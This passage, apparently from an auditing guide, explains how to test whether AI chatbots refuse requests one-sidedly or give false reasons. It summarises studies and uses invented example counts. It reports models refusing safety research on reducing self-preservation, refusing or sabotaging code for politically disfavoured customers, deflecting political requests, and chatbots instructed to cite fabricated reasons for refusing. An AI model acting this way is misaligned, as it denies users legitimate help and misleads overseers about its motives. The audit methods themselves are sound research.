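Researchers can catch these errors by comparing the translation with the passage, but they can't check a claim about what the model believed or wanted this way. Suppose a translation of the shopping assistant's activity reads "the retailer doesn't want price comparisons". The auditor can check whether the retailer wrote that in the hidden instructions, but the translation alone doesn't establish that the instruction caused the refusal.

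Reading many translations also creates more chances for a false alarm. To find out whether Claude suspected it was being tested, the researchers translated its activity at 50 random points in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any translation mentioned a test. If each translation had an independent 1% chance of a false mention, this rule would wrongly flag about 39% of conversations. The tool flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in both, people had been discussing how to design tests. An auditor looking for secret motives in refusals would need to repeat this kind of check on refusals with known causes.

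In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of another method, which lists the concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. Their version filters out more of the spurious concepts.

Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, because models may put less of their thinking into words. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new, with limits that are "poorly understood", and warns that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. For now, an internal reading is useful for raising suspicions about a refusal, but an auditor should confirm each one by another method.

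### Who can run each test

| Test | What the auditor needs | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the reason with the request | The request and the reply | Any customer |
| Remove the stated obstacle and ask again | Repeated access and a reason specific enough to remove | Any customer, for obstacles within their control |
| Remove a hidden instruction and ask again | Control of the instructions | The retailer or the AI company |
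| Plant a cue and read the explanation | Control of the place where the cue goes, and ideally the written reasoning | A customer for cues in a message; the retailer or AI company for hidden ones |
| Read internal activity | The model's weights and a tool trained for that model | Anyone for some open models; otherwise the AI company or someone it admits |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and ready-made tools for several open models, so outsiders can practise on those models but can't use the tools on a company's private model. Even an auditor with a copy of an open model might not learn why a particular shop's assistant refused, because the shop's instructions and filters aren't part of the model.

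An outsider who can't obtain the weights could still learn a lot from a test account whose hidden instructions they are allowed to edit. They could remove the retailer's instruction from the kettle example, fill in all four rows of the table, and see whether the missing model number mattered. The retailer could do this today, but it already knows the answer because it wrote the instruction.

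## How can one-sided refusals by AI systems be measured?

An auditor who can't edit a chatbot's hidden instructions can still send it hundreds of requests and count its refusals. To test for one-sided refusals, the auditor sends pairs of requests that differ only in whose interests they affect. If a shop's chatbot lists the faults of a rival's kettle but usually declines to list those of the shop's own kettle, its refusals are one-sided.

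### Building and counting the pairs

An auditor can build a pair of requests by swapping a name, asking for help with a complaint about one company and then with an identical complaint about another. The auditor can also reverse a position, asking for an essay in favour of a policy and then for one against it. Swapping a name keeps the requests more alike, since the cases for and against a policy rest on different facts.

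A grader, usually another language model, then decides whether each answer is a refusal. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a public set of prompts and grading instructions, uses a scale that runs from literal compliance to unhelpful non-compliance. Under its instructions, an answer with warnings or apologies can still count as full compliance.

Suppose an auditor sends 500 pairs and gets these invented results:

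| | Refuses side B | Answers side B |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses side A** | 30 | 40 |
| **Answers side A** | 12 | 418 |

In 448 pairs the model treated both sides alike, so those pairs can't show which side it favours. If only chance made it refuse one side of a pair, the other 52 pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

(40 − 12)² / (40 + 12) = 784 / 52 ≈ 15.1.

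Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value this large about once in 10,000 tries. Pairing the requests makes the evidence stronger. The model refused 14% of side A requests and 8.4% of side B requests. An auditor who treated the requests as unrelated would calculate that chance alone produces a gap this large about once in 200 tries.

The auditor should also report the size of the difference, here a net 28 pairs, or 5.6% of the total, because with enough pairs even a trivial difference will be statistically significant.

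As with trading records, the observations must be independent. If the 500 pairs are ten versions of 50 topics, one oddly treated topic could account for ten of the 40 refusals. In *Poli-Bias*, a study of how models judge countries in conflict, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) allowed for this by resampling whole scenarios when they calculated their margins of error.

### Political even-handedness

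Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers and counted a pair as even-handed if both answers were similarly helpful. The share of even-handed pairs ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refusal rates ranged from near zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

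*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports results for newer models, using Anthropic's definition of a refusal.

| Model | Even-handed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% |

Scores like these depend on how the test is set up. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7, and Anthropic had measured 96% for Grok 4, an earlier version of the model that scored 53% here. Anthropic also found that a model's hidden instructions can noticeably change how even-handed it is.

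Anthropic's method averages the two refusal scores in each pair, so the refusal rates don't show whether the refusals were one-sided. A rate of 8% could mean 8% on each side, or 16% on one side and none on the other. The even-handedness score would capture some of that difference, but it also depends on the quality of the answers and doesn't show which side did worse. Anthropic has published its prompts, so an auditor could rerun them and fill in the four cells used in McNemar's test.

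OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) is even less suited to the purpose. It uses about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political slants, but the questions from opposing slants aren't equivalent. On immigration, the mildly liberal question asks why conservatives oppose immigrants from the southern border, while the mildly conservative one asks about the biggest costs of an open border. OpenAI found that political refusals were rare, but it didn't publish counts by side. It also counted a refusal only if the model had no valid justification under OpenAI's Model Spec, so refusals justified by a one-sided rule in the Model Spec would not count as bias.

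An auditor can also keep the question fixed and vary who asks it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) describes an experiment that added a short biography of the user to political prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of these prompts, and GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%. In two Llama models, refusal rates varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's ideology or race, but by only 2 to 6 points with gender, age or education.

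### Topics sensitive to a government

The clearest measurements of one-sided refusal concern China. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They made three versions of each request, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often models refused the English versions.

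| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities. The fictional version serves as a control, ruling out the possibility that the Chinese models refuse any request that names a place.

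The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government, but 41.7% of requests that merely expressed opposition to it, so hostility to criticism of the government doesn't fully explain the refusals. Research on Chinese censorship has found a similar emphasis on collective action. Liu and colleagues can't tell whether the pattern came from Chinese regulation, the training data or the companies' own caution.

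CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found one-sided refusals of coding requests whose only political content was the customer's identity. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and varied the description of who the code was for. The model refused 45% of the time when the customer was Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote the code. CrowdStrike doesn't give DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate for other customers, so the comparison is only between models.

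The researchers ran the model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model itself. In its private reasoning, it often wrote a detailed plan for the code. It sometimes noted that helping "might be against policies", then decided to focus on the technical task. The user saw only a stock apology that gave no reason.

Abboud and colleagues tested seven open models on 5,600 pairs of invented conflicts, swapping which country was the aggressor. GPT-OSS-120B refused exactly one version in only 3.8% of pairs, but it often refused both. A low rate of one-sided refusals therefore doesn't show that a model helps either side.

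### The developer's interests

No good study has yet counted how often models refuse to criticise their own developer compared with its rivals. The closest work, *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), measures how favourably models answer. It asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories concerning those companies, and used other models to score the answers.

Finke and Casper compared how a company's own models and other companies' models discussed the same stories, because swapping the names in the stories would have made them false. This comparison prevents a company from seeming to receive special treatment just because its scandals were milder. Their measure of partiality runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model is entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the others. It was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and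 0.04 for OpenAI. They found no evidence of partiality in Alibaba's, Meta's or Google's models.

The result may depend on the question asked. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a test in which models estimated the chance that an AI bubble would burst. The prompt named either the model's own developer or another company. Claude models favoured Anthropic, GPT models were neutral, and Gemini models were biased against Google.

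Finke and Casper found few refusals, all by Anthropic's models, and most were refusals to take one side of an argument. They found these with a keyword search and read a sample, so they can't say whether stories about Anthropic produced more refusals than stories about its rivals. An auditor would need a very large test to find out. If the model refuses just one side in 1% of pairs, 500 pairs will yield about five such cases. Even if all five protected the developer, chance would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time.

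Developers sometimes contribute to such behaviour. Finke and Casper cite a case from February 2025 in which xAI's head of engineering acknowledged a change to Grok's hidden instructions. The change had led Grok to block sources that said Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

### The model's own interests

Some requests affect the model itself, for example by helping researchers retrain it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how models respond to such requests in simulations where a model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often.

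The researchers varied whether the assistant was working on itself or on a different model, which made no difference to the overall refusal rate. But the two newer Claude models refused far more often when the research aimed, for example, to reduce a model's self-preservation than when it aimed to improve a model's mathematics. The researchers had chosen the safety topics partly because early versions of these models responded to them unusually, so the rates don't represent safety research in general.

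### Other explanations for a one-sided result

Mirrored requests may carry different risks. Organising a petition may be more dangerous in Beijing than in Washington, and a model trained to protect users could reasonably treat the two requests differently. The American models also refused more of the requests set in China, which fits this explanation. Their gap of 23 percentage points can serve as a rough allowance for the extra risk. The Chinese models' gap was about 62 points, which leaves about 39 points unexplained.

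An auditor can also ask outside judges to rate the harm of both requests in each pair before the test, and discard pairs that are unequally harmful. Some requests have no equally harmful counterpart on the other side. For example, a leaflet that tells parents vaccines are poison is more dangerous than one that tells them vaccines are safe.

A model may also treat two scenarios differently because it finds one less plausible. Abboud and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the pairs involving real tensions or conflicts. When they told the models to accept the scenario as hypothetical, three models, including Qwen3.5-122B, became more even-handed. Part of the imbalance therefore probably came from judgements about plausibility.

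Graders make mistakes too. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders. Random errors mostly make a real asymmetry harder to detect. If a grader mistook 3% of genuine answers on each side for refusals, the split of 40 to 12 in the invented example would become about 51 to 24, and McNemar's statistic would fall from 15 to about 10, which is still strong evidence of asymmetry.

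Errors on one side only are more dangerous. If the grader made those mistakes only on side A, a fair model with a true split of 12 to 12 would appear to split about 25 to 12, and the test would wrongly flag it. The auditor can guard against this by hiding the names from the grader. Abboud and colleagues did so, and their scores barely changed. Liu and colleagues had two people check 480 answers without seeing the AI graders' labels, and the two sets of labels agreed closely.

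Refusals can also depend on a request's language or stated purpose. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili. According to *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Claude's refusal rate for one experiment on AI distress rose from 15–17% to 51% when the user said it was not for research.

The auditor should write each pair in several ways and make the same changes to both sides. They also need to know how much the answers vary when only the wording changes. Abboud and colleagues measured this by rewording the opening sentence while keeping the countries the same. On their 15-point scale of unequal treatment, swapping the countries added, beyond the effect of rewording, 1.24 points for countries in tension or conflict and 0.57 points for fictional or uncontested ones.

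### Refusals disguised as answers

A model can avoid a task without openly refusing it. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers were deflections, such as advice to use official channels, compared with 2% in English. An auditor who counted only open refusals would have greatly overestimated how helpful the models were in Chinese. Counting the deflections as failures to help widened the gap between requests about China and those about other countries.

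Graders can miss one-sided refusals. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes answers that sounded helpful and neutral but said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed. GPT-5 sometimes graded pairs with such answers as even-handed when Claude did not. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that when a refusal presents both sides, developers score it as a centrist answer, which can make the refusal look balanced.

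The best approach is to count full refusals, partial refusals and compliance separately, as *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) does. The auditor can then run McNemar's test twice, first counting partial refusals as refusals and then counting them as answers. If an asymmetry appears in only one version, the result depends on how the auditor classifies partial refusals.

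Poor work is harder to classify. DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt didn't mention a customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this, and suggests it was a side effect of political training. A count of refusals would miss the problem, so an auditor also has to grade the answers without knowing which side each was written for.

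### One-sided refusals and false reasons

A model can refuse one side more often and still give a true reason. In Finke and Casper's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to tell a user whether to boycott Anthropic, saying, "I have an obvious conflict of interest here". If the model would readily advise a user on whether to boycott OpenAI, its refusals would be one-sided. We should expect this if the stated reason is true, because the conflict exists only when the company is Anthropic.

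Conversely, a model can treat both sides equally and give a false reason every time. Suppose a company wants to stay out of the news before an election. It instructs its chatbot to refuse to write campaign speeches for any party and to blame a technical fault. An auditor who sends 500 mirrored pairs of requests will get 1,000 refusals and no one-sided pairs, so the chatbot will look even-handed. But the stated reason is fabricated, and the refusals are self-serving because they protect the company's reputation.

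Equal refusal rates across groups don't establish that the stated reason for refusing is true. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate text-based environments, four Claude models refused 3,696 items, and 99.4% of the refusals cited restrictions on "violative cyber content". Claude Fable 5.1 refused 40.9% of the items in each of two groups that the researchers compared. To find out whether the refused items contained anything dangerous, an auditor would have to examine them or remove the suspected cyber content and ask again.

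A paired test can help check a stated reason if the auditor swaps the feature the model cites. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, the Claude models sometimes said they shouldn't help train themselves, but they refused just as often overall when the work concerned a different model. This casts doubt on the stated reason but doesn't disprove it, because only some refusals cited it and the purpose of the research may have been enough on its own to cause a refusal. A reason that states a general rule is easier to disprove. If a chatbot declines to criticise its developer, saying it never criticises companies, but then criticises a rival, that single pair disproves the reason.
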